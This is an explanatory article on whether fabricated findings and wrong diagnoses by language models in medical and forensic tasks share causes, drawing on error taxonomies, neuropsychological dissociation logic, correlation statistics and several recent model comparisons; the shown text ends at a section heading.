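# Whether factual fabrication and diagnostic reasoning failures in language models have separate causes

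## What are fabrication and diagnostic reasoning failure, and how are they measured?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Hospitals and researchers now use these models to summarize consultations as notes, draft reports and propose diagnoses. Two kinds of error recur in this work. In fabrication, the model states a finding that the case material does not contain. In a diagnostic reasoning failure, it reaches the wrong diagnosis from findings that the material does contain. Studies often loosely call both errors hallucination, and whether they have the same cause is an open question.

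In an invented case, a 52-year-old man collapses at work and dies. His source record, which is everything the model receives (history, examination, test results and images), mentions epilepsy since childhood and two days of chest tightness. The autopsy found a fresh clot blocking a main artery of the heart, a heart weighing 510 grams, and congested lungs. There is no toxicology report and no note of whether anyone took blood for one. Graders compare the model's answer with the reference diagnosis, which is coronary thrombosis. A model asked for the cause of death could produce any of four outputs.

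| | Right cause | Wrong cause |
|---|---|---|
| **No invented finding** | "Coronary thrombosis. The record has no toxicology results." | "Sudden death in epilepsy. The record has no toxicology results." |
| **Invented finding** | "Coronary thrombosis. The toxicology screen was negative." | "Sudden death in epilepsy. The toxicology screen was negative." |

The question is worth asking because a model can get one thing right and the other wrong in the same report. A report that names the clot and adds a negative screen gets full marks for accuracy, even though the laboratory test may never have taken place. If a report instead attributes the death to epilepsy but keeps strictly to the record, it passes any audit for invented content and still gives the wrong cause of death. If models always got both right or both wrong, some would simply be worse than others, and there would be little to investigate.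 Regular mixed outputs would make a single general weakness less plausible, but inferring separate causes from them requires a stricter rule.

### Fabrication and the errors that resemble it

A fabrication is a specific finding, test, event or reference that the model states as fact but that neither appears in the source record or the world nor follows from them. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death*, gave four models the files of 118 real deaths in June 2025. Their example of "fabricated information" is toxicological testing that appears in a model's analysis but not in the case materials.

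Misstating a recorded value is a different error. If the model wrongly gives the heart's weight as 410 grams, a reader can check the figure against the record. Fu and colleagues classify a wrong organ weight as factual incorrectness, but some of their cases fit that category less clearly. Gemini 2.5 Pro described scrapes on a dead person's thighs, knees and elbow as scald burns, although the microscopy showed none of the tissue damage that defines a scald. They classify this as a factual error, but it could equally be a reasoning failure, because the wounds were in the record and the model drew the wrong conclusion about how they arose.

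Omission is the reverse of fabrication, because the output leaves out something the record contains. In another of the forensic cases, the file did include toxicology, negative for alcohol and common drugs, but Gemini 2.5 Pro never used it to rule out poisoning. The graders took a point off for the quality of the inference. Papers differ on whether an omission is also a hallucination. Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, note that no definition of hallucination is universally accepted, and they exclude omissions from their own. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, includes some cases in which a model drops crucial details from a document.

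A model can also repeat a falsehood that the user supplied. Suppose a user asks, "Given the negative toxicology screen, what killed him?" when the record shows no negative screen. If the model reasons from that premise, it has failed to check the record, but the user made up the result. An experiment that plants false statements measures how readily a model accepts them, which may be weak evidence of how often the model would invent a negative screen itself.

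Fabrication is hardest to distinguish from reasonable inference. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o summarise 31 telephone calls in which doctors arranged to transfer patients with suspected heart attacks. Two resident physicians listened to each recording and scored the summary, counting anything they could not verify in the audio as a hallucination. In one call the doctors mentioned cirrhosis and an altered mental state. The summary named hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function that liver disease can cause, and the raters marked it as a hallucination because nobody on the call had said it. They also marked a hallucination when the model inferred from words such as "pale" that a patient's circulation was unstable. Wrenn and colleagues consider these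 inferences clinically valid and suggest that future studies score them separately from fabrication. The summaries also contained clearer errors. Several times, the model listed a drug as given when a doctor had said it was being considered or was ready to give.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) uses an older and opposite rule, which does not count a statement as hallucination if a reader can infer it from the source. This rule suits the present question better, but it is hard to apply when the source makes a conclusion likely without establishing it. For example, cirrhosis and confusion make hepatic encephalopathy likely but do not exclude a stroke or an infection, so a summary that states it as fact presents an uncertain diagnosis as certain. If this is an error, it is an error of reasoning. A study that scores it as hallucination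 creates a link between the two failures in its measurements, whatever their underlying causes, because any model that overreaches in diagnosis will also show more hallucination.

### True, faithful and repeatable

Output is faithful when it agrees with the source and factual when it agrees with the world. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a text says Google was founded in 2001, and a model that has read it answers 1998, which is true but unfaithful. In the invented case, a laboratory might have tested the man's blood, found nothing, and never sent the result to the file. The model's "negative screen" would then be true by luck. Graders could not know this, so they have to score facts about a particular patient against the record, although they can check a journal reference against the world.

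The same text can score very differently on the two standards. Maynez and colleagues asked raters to mark unsupported content in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. The raters found some in 76.9% of the summaries written by BBC journalists and in 73.1% of those from the best of the four models tested, so the journalists did slightly worse on faithfulness alone. But the journalists had presumably added true background (the researchers assumed this and did not check it), whereas over 90% of the model's hallucinations were erroneous. The models were small by present standards, but this problem with scoring does not depend on model size.

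Errors also differ in whether they recur when a model is asked the same question again. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) distinguish arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, from systematic ones. Arbitrary errors change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance element in generating text. For example, a model given identical instructions and asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the correct variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Systematic errors recur every time, and may stem from mistakes in the training data or from consistent failures of reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues think it unhelpful to put such different mechanisms under one label.

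Their way of detecting arbitrary errors is to sample several answers to the same question, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose ten runs on the invented case give "toxicology negative" six times and "no toxicology on file" four times. Then H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67, a sign of instability. If all ten runs give "toxicology negative", H is zero and the method flags nothing, even though every report contains the same fabrication. Because a model can fabricate consistently, and can also switch between two diagnoses from run to run, the distinction between arbitrary and systematic errors does not match the distinction between fabrication and reasoning failure.

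### Where a diagnosis can go wrong

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine's *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a cycle in which clinicians gather information, interpret it, and form a working diagnosis, repeating these steps until they are satisfied with the explanation. The working diagnosis is often a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings. For a model that receives a finished record, the cycle reduces to four tasks: gathering the findings, listing candidate diagnoses, weighing the candidates against the evidence, and concluding.

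When gathering information, the model might overlook the line about the clot or fail to notice that toxicology is missing. *Misdiagnosis of obstetrical cases and the clinical and cost consequences to patients* calls a failure to collect the necessary information an exploratory error, and a wrong inference from information already in hand a synthesis error. The two are not fully independent. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* found that students missed information because they did not know which test they needed, did not see that it mattered in this case, or were not considering any diagnosis that called for it. In that last situation, information is missing because the list of possible diagnoses is incomplete.

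In 55 decisions studied in *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix*, doctors listed an average of 2.3 suspected diagnoses after only 1.9 pieces of information, then looked at about six more pieces. Later evidence does not help a condition that was never listed, unless someone reopens the list. In *Analysis of diagnostic error cases among Japanese residents*, 33 residents each looked back on one of their own mistakes. 78.1% blamed a failure or delay in considering the right diagnosis, and 61.3% blamed a failure to give physical findings their proper weight. These are recollections from a small group, and one mistake could involve several failures. In the invented case, giving the long history of epilepsy more weight than a blocked coronary artery would be a weighing error.

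Concluding too soon is called premature closure, which *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses* defines as choosing a final diagnosis before processing enough information. The National Academies' cycle guards against this with an ongoing check on whether the team has collected enough information to explain the patient's problem. Fabrication can lead to premature closure by undermining this check. With no toxicology result on file, a careful reader of the man's record has to leave poisoning open or ask for the test, but an invented negative screen removes the apparent need to do either. According to one proposal, the gap-filling hypothesis, models fabricate because clinical texts usually look complete, and a missing result is the kind of gap they would fill.

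### What the percentages count

Studies may report the hallucination rate as a share of sentences or of whole responses. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known sentence-level figure. The researchers had GPT-4, now several generations old, write notes from transcripts of primary-care consultations, in 18 experiments of 25 transcripts each. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the baseline prompts.

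The study classified only 82 of the 191 hallucinated sentences as fabrications, or 0.63% of all sentences. Another 56 negated something clinically relevant, and 33 mixed up unrelated topics. The remaining 20 proposed a cause that the transcript did not explicitly support, which puts them closer to diagnostic reasoning than to fabrication. The number of hallucinations also varied widely by method. One prompt produced 9 over its 25 notes, while a procedure that first broke the transcript into separate facts produced 54.

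The study's omission rate has a different denominator from its hallucination rate. It is the share of transcript sentences that were omitted, 1,712 of 49,590, or 3.45%. GPT-4 made about nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, averaging 3.8 omissions and 0.42 hallucinated sentences per note, even though the omission rate is only a little over twice the hallucination rate.

How many notes contained a hallucination is a separate matter, and invented numbers show how far the answers can diverge. Take 100 reports of 30 sentences each, with inventions in 45 of the 3,000 sentences. The rate per sentence is 1.5%. If the 45 sentences fall in 45 different reports, the rate per response is 45%. If they cluster in five reports, nine to each, it is 5%. When errors strike sentences independently with probability p, a response of n sentences contains at least one with probability

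1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

so longer responses look worse even when p stays the same. Asgari and colleagues' notes averaged 29 sentences. On the assumption of independence, about 35% of them would have contained a hallucination, and the counts allow at most 42%. The paper does not give the actual share.

The threshold for counting an error matters as much as the unit. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) graded references written by three models on a scale. Any inaccuracy counted as hallucination, but only the top score counted as fabrication. GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 had similar hallucination rates (69% and 73% of citations) but very different fabrication rates (27% and 50%).

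Diagnostic accuracy is normally the share of cases in which the final diagnosis matches the reference. Graders must first decide what counts as a match. *Diagnostic Performance of a Large Language Model* separates the underlying cause of death, which starts the chain of events, from the immediate cause, which ends it. A model that answers "coronary artery disease" for the man in the example has named the underlying cause but left out the immediate one, the clot. Reasoning is harder to judge than the diagnosis. In Fu and colleagues' study, two pathologists scored conclusions and inference separately on five-point scales. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), ranged from 0.67 to 0.82 on the four main models' conclusions but only from 0.50 to 0.58 on the inference behind them. In the study of transfer calls, average kappa over all the ratings was 0.19, partly because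 most scores were at the top of the scale. Measurements this noisy can make two related failures look unrelated.

A grader has to judge both the diagnosis and the invented content in an output to place it in one of the four cells of the toxicology example. A per-sentence fabrication rate from one set of notes and an accuracy score from another set of cases are not enough, even when both come from the same model, because they describe different outputs.

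## What results would show that the two failures have separate causes?

If graders check one set of outputs for both invented findings and wrong diagnoses, their results could have four main explanations. The failures may have separate causes. For example, a model might invent toxicology results because most autopsy reports contain them, and misjudge a blocked artery because it learned too little cardiology. One common cause might produce both failures, such as a tendency to settle on a plausible story without checking it against the record. That tendency may also contribute to both while each failure has other causes of its own. Or one failure may cause the other, as when the model invents a negative toxicology screen, rules out poisoning because of it, and reaches the wrong diagnosis.

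| Causal structure | Correlation across models | Co-occurrence within a case | Effect of a remedy aimed at one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate causes** | None, once general capability is accounted for | About as often as chance | Only the targeted failure changes |
| **One common cause** | Strong | Well above chance | Both failures change |
| **Partly shared causes** | Weak to moderate | Somewhat above chance | Both change if the remedy acts on the shared part, otherwise one |
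| **Chain from fabrication to misdiagnosis** | Present, but weak if most misdiagnoses have other sources | Above chance, mainly where the invented finding bears on the diagnosis | Less fabrication improves diagnosis, but better reasoning does not reduce fabrication |

A link between the two failures would appear as a negative correlation between fabrication rate and diagnostic accuracy, because accuracy is higher when there are fewer diagnostic failures. The diagnosis can also cause the fabrication, if a model first diagnoses epilepsy and then fabricates a negative screen to support it. In that case, better diagnosis would reduce fabrication.

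The two failures may occur together more often than chance predicts simply because some cases are harder than others. Suppose a model fabricates in 20% of cases and misdiagnoses 30%. If the failures were independent, both would occur in 6% of cases. Now suppose half the cases have sparse records, with failure rates of 35% and 50%, and the other half have full records, with rates of 5% and 10%. Even if the failures are independent within each half, both occur in 9% of cases overall, rather than 6%. Running the model repeatedly on the same case removes this problem, because the record stays fixed while the output varies.

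Software that deletes unsupported sentences after the model has chosen its diagnosis will reduce fabrication without changing diagnostic accuracy, whether or not the two failures share a cause. That result therefore would not show that the causes are separate. The last column of the table applies only to remedies that change how the model produces its answer.

### Dissociation in patients with brain damage

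Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they use the effects of an injury to infer what different abilities depend on. If a patient fails one task but performs another normally, they call it a single dissociation. As Davies recounts in *Double Dissociation* (2010), the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber explained in 1955 why this is weak evidence that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. Damage to the temporal lobes impaired patients' ability to tell things apart by sight. Even if the same patients could still tell things apart by touch, both abilities might depend on the temporal lobes, with sight more vulnerable to damage. Damage elsewhere that impaired touch and spared sight would be better evidence. Teuber called the two opposite patterns together a double dissociation. Tim Shallice, who later formalized much of this reasoning, gave a simpler example of why a single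 dissociation is weak evidence: a patient who can read common words but not rare ones doesn't necessarily have two reading systems, because rare words are harder.

Memory loss and confabulation illustrate how much a single dissociation can establish. In neurology, confabulation means a false account that a patient gives sincerely, whereas Farquhar and colleagues use the word for arbitrary errors. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, whose memory is poor because of frontal brain damage. He says he has been married for four months, but he has been married for 30 years. Asked how he can already have four children, he says, also falsely, that they are adopted.

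Memory loss alone is not enough to produce such answers, since many amnesic patients do not confabulate. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) reviews experiments on patients who confabulate and act on their false beliefs. Patients looked through a long series of pictures and pointed out any repeats, then did the same again with the same pictures. Every picture looked familiar in the second run, so patients had to sense whether it had already appeared in that run. Amnesic patients who did not confabulate performed as well as in the first run, but the confabulating patients wrongly identified many more pictures as repeats. All the confabulating patients with well-defined brain damage had damage in one region at the base of the frontal lobes or in areas directly connected to that region.

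However, these patients are also amnesic. Memory loss occurs without confabulation, but the syndrome Schnider describes does not occur without memory loss, so confabulation might require memory loss plus a second fault. The causes would then be partly shared. The location of the damage is evidence of a second fault regardless of how hard the tasks are. Researchers still disagree about damage to the hippocampus, which is needed to form new memories. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* cites a review of 79 confabulating patients, none with hippocampal damage, and concludes that confabulators keep at least part of the hippocampus. Schnider replies that some have extensive damage there.

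Short-term and long-term memory provide a full double dissociation. After surgery on both temporal lobes, a patient known as HM could still repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. KF, who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned new material normally. According to the leading theory, information reached long-term memory through short-term memory, so KF's injury should have impaired both. His normal learning counted against that theory, and Shallice at first called the case "theoretically impossible".

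The equivalent for language models would be one model that rarely invents facts but diagnoses badly and another that often invents facts but diagnoses well. This would be weaker evidence than a comparison between patients. Neuropsychologists assume that healthy people share the same mental architecture and that injury only removes parts of it. Models from different companies don't start from a common model, and they differ in size, training data and much else, any of which could explain the opposite results. Changing one thing in a single model comes closer to the effect of an injury.

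### What a double dissociation leaves open

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that one process can produce both single and double dissociations. This can happen when the tasks differ in difficulty, as three invented models illustrate.

| | Answers without fabrication | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 95% | 80% |
| **Model B** | 40% | 60% |
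| **Model C** | 70% | 90% |

Model A scores higher than Model B on both diagnosis and avoiding fabrication, so it may simply be the better model. A scores higher on avoiding fabrication than on diagnosis, and B does the reverse. This pattern resembles a double dissociation, but it could also appear if fabrication falls faster than misdiagnosis as models improve.

A and C contrast more strongly, because A fabricates less and C diagnoses better. Shallice showed that only this kind of cross-over rules out a difference in task difficulty as the explanation, and *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof. If a single quantity raises both scores, A must have more of it than C because A fabricates less, and C must have more of it than A because C diagnoses better, which is impossible.

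The proof assumes that increasing the quantity never lowers either score, which could be false for language models. A model that gives definite answers more readily might name the right diagnosis more often but also invent more findings. This one trait would then raise one score and lower the other, producing a cross-over without a second cause.

Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter test, called reversed association, in which the two scores must rise together between some conditions and move in opposite directions between others. The invented models meet this test because both scores rise from B to C, but one rises and the other falls from C to A. No single trait can produce this pattern if each score moves in only one direction as the trait increases, but a trait that helps up to a point and then does harm could. Kadlec and van Rooij show in *Beyond Existence* that a reversed association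 establishes only that at least two processes are at work, and one may still depend on the other.

Real scores also contain noise. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with only one mechanism that still produced apparent double dissociations, which were just the two tails of a bell curve of performance. Anyone who searches a long leaderboard for two models with opposite profiles will probably find a pair by chance, so the pair needs testing again on new cases.

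A different objection is that one system can break in more than one way. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, studied an artificial neural network that used the meanings of written words to pronounce them and had no separate parts for abstract and concrete words. Damage to one set of connections mainly impaired its reading of abstract words, and damage to another mainly impaired its reading of concrete ones. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, found a similar result in a network that learned English past tenses. The intact network got every verb right. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it got 75% of regular verbs right but only 22% of irregular ones. When they instead hid the regular ending 60% of the time during training, to simulate hearing loss, it got 38% of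 regular verbs and 97% of irregular ones right.

Bullinaria replies in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that his own simulations and Plaut's agree, and that the dispute is largely over the word "module". Plaut's two sets of connections contributed to the two kinds of word to different degrees, so damaging them had different effects. Bullinaria got a cross-over from a network with no such division, but only by carefully balancing how common the words were against how regular they were, and by using two types of damage.

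This objection is much weaker for language models, because the two failures can have separate causes even if the model has no separate modules for diagnosis and for sticking to the record. McClelland and Lupyan's network was a single system, but its two patterns of error had different causes, missing connections and faulty input. Inferring two causes from a double dissociation would have been correct there, although inferring two modules would have been a mistake.

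Telling separate causes from partly shared ones is harder. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another with the opposite allergy. People digest both foods with almost entirely the same system, yet a small difference in chemistry is enough to produce this extreme double dissociation. Similarly, a common weakness could cause most of the failures in two models with opposite profiles.

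Davies accepts that other explanations are always possible, but denies that neuropsychologists ever needed a double dissociation to count as proof. He argues that it supports whichever theory best explains it together with all the other evidence, and that it can favor one theory over another without being conclusive. This seems the right standard here. A reliable cross-over would count against a single common cause that affects both scores in the same direction. Working out how much the two failures share would then require evidence from remedies.

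### Why a weak correlation is poor evidence of separate causes

If models' fabrication rates barely correlate with their diagnostic accuracy, it is tempting to conclude that the causes are separate. But noise in either measure also weakens the correlation. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect measurement. When the errors in the two scores are independent,

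observed r = true r × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Suppose the true correlation is −0.8, and the reliabilities are 0.5 for the fabrication score and 0.7 for the diagnosis score. The observed correlation is then −0.8 × √0.35, or about −0.47. Measurement error alone has reduced the variation the two scores share from 64% to 22%.

The formula uses the reliabilities of the scores being correlated. A model's average over 100 cases is usually much more reliable than a single rating, so poor agreement between graders weakens correlations within cases more than correlations across models. If the same grader scores both failures, the errors in the two scores may also be correlated. For example, a doctor who spots an invented test may mark the diagnosis more harshly, which would make the link between the failures look stronger than it is.

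A narrow range of ability also weakens correlations. Studies often compare only the current leading models, which may differ little in ability. If the true correlation across all models is −0.8, and a study samples models with half the usual spread in accuracy, the standard formula for restricted range gives a correlation of about −0.55 before any measurement noise. Noise then has a larger effect than it would across all models, because it stays the same size while the real differences are smaller.

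Most important, a correlation across only a few models can take almost any value by chance. To pass the usual test of statistical significance, r has to exceed about 0.75 in size with seven models, and 0.95 with four, the number of main models in Fu and colleagues' forensic study. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two safety tests for AI agents. The rank correlation between them was −0.64 across seven models, an apparent trade-off between recognizing harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks, but +0.02 across 18. In a quarter of the random sets of seven drawn from those 18, the correlation was at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative.

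### Why a strong correlation may reflect only general capability

A strong correlation can be just as hard to interpret, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that a single dimension accounted for 70.8% of the variation in 26 chat models' scores on 12 benchmarks, from arithmetic to medical exam questions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar figure, 75%, for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Larger models with more training may therefore both fabricate less and diagnose better without any specific connection between the two. If general capability correlates at −0.8 with fabrication and +0.8 with diagnostic accuracy, it alone would produce a correlation of −0.64 between them.

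General capability is a common cause in a loose sense, but it would equally link fabrication to arithmetic, so it does little to explain why a model invents a toxicology screen. A more informative common cause would have to link fabrication to misdiagnosis more closely than capability links either to unrelated tasks.

The general factor does not cover every benchmark. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those meant to measure the same capability ranked models consistently, while safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. Its method cannot show why, but one possible reason is that some safety concepts have several dimensions. Researchers therefore need to measure in each study whether fabrication tracks capability.

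The usual solution is to adjust for capability. Wang and colleagues ranked models on two general knowledge tests, removed the part of each safety score that this ranking predicted, and correlated the remainders. Two measures of compliance with harmful requests still correlated at +0.72 across 19 models, so a real connection can survive the adjustment. Finding no correlation after the adjustment is weaker evidence, because a small sample can miss a real one. Wang and colleagues found no remaining link between safety scores and success at customer service tasks, but noted that a sample of that size could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more.

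Adjusting for general capability can also hide a common cause. Suppose both failures arise because a model does not check its statements against the evidence, and general benchmarks partly measure its ability to do so. Adjusting for benchmark scores would then also remove the effect of the common cause, and the failures would look separate when they are not. Experiments that change one thing in a single model are less prone to this problem, because researchers can test whether the model's general capability stayed the same.

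## Do models that fabricate less also diagnose better?

Models that fabricate less do tend to diagnose better, but the correlation is weak, and the evidence comes from comparisons of four to fifteen models each. Six studies published in 2025 and 2026 scored several models on both hallucination and diagnosis, or a task similar to diagnosis. The researchers define hallucination in different ways, and none of them set out mainly to test whether the two failures have separate causes. Most of the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the error rates are out of date. The relation between the two kinds of error may change more slowly than the rates, but only one of the six studies includes models as recent as GPT-5.

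### Two apparent dissociations

In Fu and colleagues' study of 118 deaths, DeepSeek-R1 seems to have reasoned best of the four main models but also fabricated most often. It scored highest for the quality of its inference, yet 15 of its reports contained fabricated information, compared with 14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 for GPT-4o and 9 for OpenAI's o3. Two forensic experts checked every report for six types of hallucination and settled their disagreements by discussion. The accuracy of the conclusions did not differ detectably between the models (p = 0.28, where p is the probability of differences at least this large if the models were equally accurate).

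The percentages that Fu and colleagues print beside these counts do not match a total of 118 reports. They give 15 reports as 17.7%, which implies a total of about 85, and Gemini's 26 reports with factual errors as 30.68%, which no whole-number total would produce. However, 30.68 is exactly 26 times 1.18, and nearly all the other percentages for the four models follow the same rule. Someone probably multiplied the counts by 1.18 instead of dividing by it. In that case the counts are right, and the fabrication rates are 12.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.6% for o3, rather than the published 17.7% and 10.6%.

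DeepSeek-R1 fabricated on 15 cases and o3 on 9, a gap that could easily be due to chance. If the models never fabricated on the same case, there were 24 cases in which exactly one of them did. If both were equally prone to fabricate, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 9 would occur about 31% of the time. The probability can be smaller if they fabricated on some of the same cases, because shared cases drop out of the comparison, but it falls below the usual 5% threshold only if all nine of o3's cases were among DeepSeek-R1's fifteen. This gap is also the widest of the six between pairs of models, so singling it out after seeing the results makes it look more surprising than it is.

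DeepSeek-R1's lead over o3 in inference quality could also be due to chance (p = 0.32). So the models with the most and the fewest fabrications reasoned about equally well, and their underlying fabrication rates may be about equal too. DeepSeek-R1 and o3 both reliably beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on inference. Fabrication showed no matching difference, but with so few fabrications, a test could detect a difference only if one model fabricated about twice as often as another.

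Fu and colleagues give a confusing account of their two quality scores. They describe "a clear disconnect" between the quality of reasoning and the accuracy of conclusions in their discussion, but call the same two measures "highly correlated" in their conclusion. These statements could both be true if the scores rise and fall together from case to case, while the models' averages differ on inference but not on accuracy. But the article gives no correlation coefficient, and the two pathologists agreed only moderately about inference.

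The team also ran a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 on a local machine for 30 of the cases, and the results are weak evidence of a link between fabrication and diagnostic performance. The smaller model fabricated in 7 of its 30 reports (23.3%), and its inference was worse than the full model's.

The second apparent dissociation comes from a study of radiotherapy accidents. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026) gave four models the narrative part of 19 published incident reports and asked for the root causes. The task resembles diagnosis because the model must infer the cause of a bad outcome from an incomplete account. A national panel of experts had already written up the causes of each incident, and these served as the reference. Two of five medical physicists rated each answer without knowing which model had produced it.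 They marked a hallucination if the answer contained fabricated, irrelevant or inaccurate information that the incident description did not support.

The hallucination rates were 11% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29% for Grok 3, 32% for GPT-4o and 61% for o3. The researchers call the performance of all four models satisfactory. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of the panel's causes a model found with the share of its own causes that matched the panel's, ranged only from 0.64 to 0.73, with no detectable difference (p = 0.23). On these figures, the models differ greatly in how often they fabricate but hardly at all in how well they reason.

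The physicists' other ratings don't support that reading. They judged 92% of the causes that Gemini named to be correct, against 77% for o3, and rated Gemini's overall performance 4.82 out of 5, against 3.76 for o3. Both differences were statistically significant. "Satisfactory" therefore covers a wide range, and o3, which hallucinated most, also produced the analysis the physicists liked least. The similar F1 scores are weak evidence against this, because F1 varied so much between incidents (a standard deviation of about 0.27) that a sample of 19 could easily fail to reveal a real gap of 0.08 between Gemini and o3.

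Three models appear in both studies, and their positions reverse.

| | Forensic deaths: reports with a fabrication | Forensic deaths: inference quality | Radiotherapy incidents: hallucination rate | Radiotherapy incidents: logical reasoning (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 9 | Highest of the three | 61% | 4.08 |
| **GPT-4o** | 11 | Middle | 32% | 4.37 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 14 | Lowest | 11% | 4.79 |

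o3 fabricated least and reasoned best on the forensic cases, but fabricated most and reasoned worst on the radiotherapy incidents. Some of these differences could be due to chance, including all those in forensic fabrication, but o3 reliably beat Gemini on inference in the forensic study and reliably lost to it on reasoning in the radiotherapy study. General capability, a common reason for two scores to move together, is a poor explanation here because both studies tested the same models. How well a model copes with a particular task may affect both failures. The graders may also have produced the link, since the same physicists marked both hallucination and reasoning in the radiotherapy study.

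The reversal also means that a model's fabrication rate is not fixed. Combining o3's fabrication rate from one of these studies with its diagnostic skill from the other would produce a dissociation that appears in neither study.

Wang and colleagues describe an incident report about a routine alert during daily imaging, with no harm to the patient and no workflow failure. One model declined to name a root cause. The experts agreed on review that this was the right interpretation, but the model failed every performance measure. The other three models named causes that the report did not adequately support. An evaluation that always expects an answer can therefore give its lowest scores to a model that fabricates nothing, which would obscure any link between fabricating less and diagnosing better.

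### Newer models and matched pairs

The newest models in the six studies are GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, all from 2025. Yang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases*, using ClinMM-Bench, a benchmark they built from 1,089 published case reports and their 3,760 images. Each case has an average of 5.45 rounds, and the model updates its diagnosis as new findings arrive. The researchers compared 15 systems, counting different settings of the same model separately.

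Two language models scored each diagnosis from 0 (wrong) to 2 (completely correct), and the researchers averaged the two scores. To measure hallucination, the researchers split each tested model's reasoning into single statements and calculated the share that the reference reasoning did not support.

GPT-5 on its medium reasoning setting diagnosed best, with an average score of 1.140 and a completely correct answer in 33.9% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro hallucinated least, with 8.5% of its statements unsupported, but its diagnostic score was 1.038. It also gave fewer completely correct diagnoses than Claude 4.5 Sonnet (28.7%) and GPT-5 on its minimal setting (27.3%). Because GPT-5 diagnosed better than Gemini but hallucinated more, the results are evidence against a single ability behind both scores. That evidence is weaker than one would expect from 1,089 cases, because the two judges, GPT-5 on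 the medium setting and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, also graded their own diagnoses. If GPT-5 favored its own answers even slightly, that would have widened its lead over Gemini.

Further down the table, the two measures mostly agree. The commercial models generally beat the open-weight ones (which anyone can download) on both diagnosis and hallucination, but general capability alone would explain that. ClinMM-Bench provides better evidence because it includes five pairs of models of the same size and family that differ in one respect. In two pairs, one model had extra medical training. In the other three, one model was a "thinking" version, which works through a longer chain of reasoning before it answers.

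| Pair | Diagnostic score | Change in hallucination score |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 4B, with medical training** | 0.435 → 0.485 | −0.064 |
| **Gemma 27B, with medical training** | 0.591 → 0.606 | −0.020 |
| **Qwen3-VL 4B, thinking version** | 0.551 → 0.509 | +0.028 |
| **Qwen3-VL 8B, thinking version** | 0.598 → 0.573 | +0.018 |
| **Qwen3-VL 32B, thinking version** | 0.718 → 0.657 | +0.034 |

In all five pairs, the two measures improved together or worsened together. Medical training raised the diagnostic score and reduced hallucination, and longer reasoning did the opposite. Among the thinking versions, the largest drop in diagnostic score came with the largest rise in hallucination, and the smallest drop with the smallest rise. Because the models in each pair are the same size, this is better evidence of a link than a comparison between companies. However, the pairs cover only two kinds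 of change, repeated at different model sizes, and medical training presumably alters much besides the tendency to fabricate.

The scoring rule may also have created part of the link. A statement counted as a hallucination if the reference reasoning did not support it, and the reference reasoning argues for the correct disease. A model that argues for the wrong disease will make many statements that the reference lacks, including some that are true of the patient. In other cases, models did invent findings. For example, one patient had a cavernoma, a cluster of abnormal blood vessels in the brain, and a model described cysts and the head of a tapeworm that the images did not show, then diagnosed a parasitic infection. The score does not show whether the model invented the findings first and based its diagnosis on them, or chose the diagnosis first and invented findings to support it.

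### Fewer hallucinations, better answers

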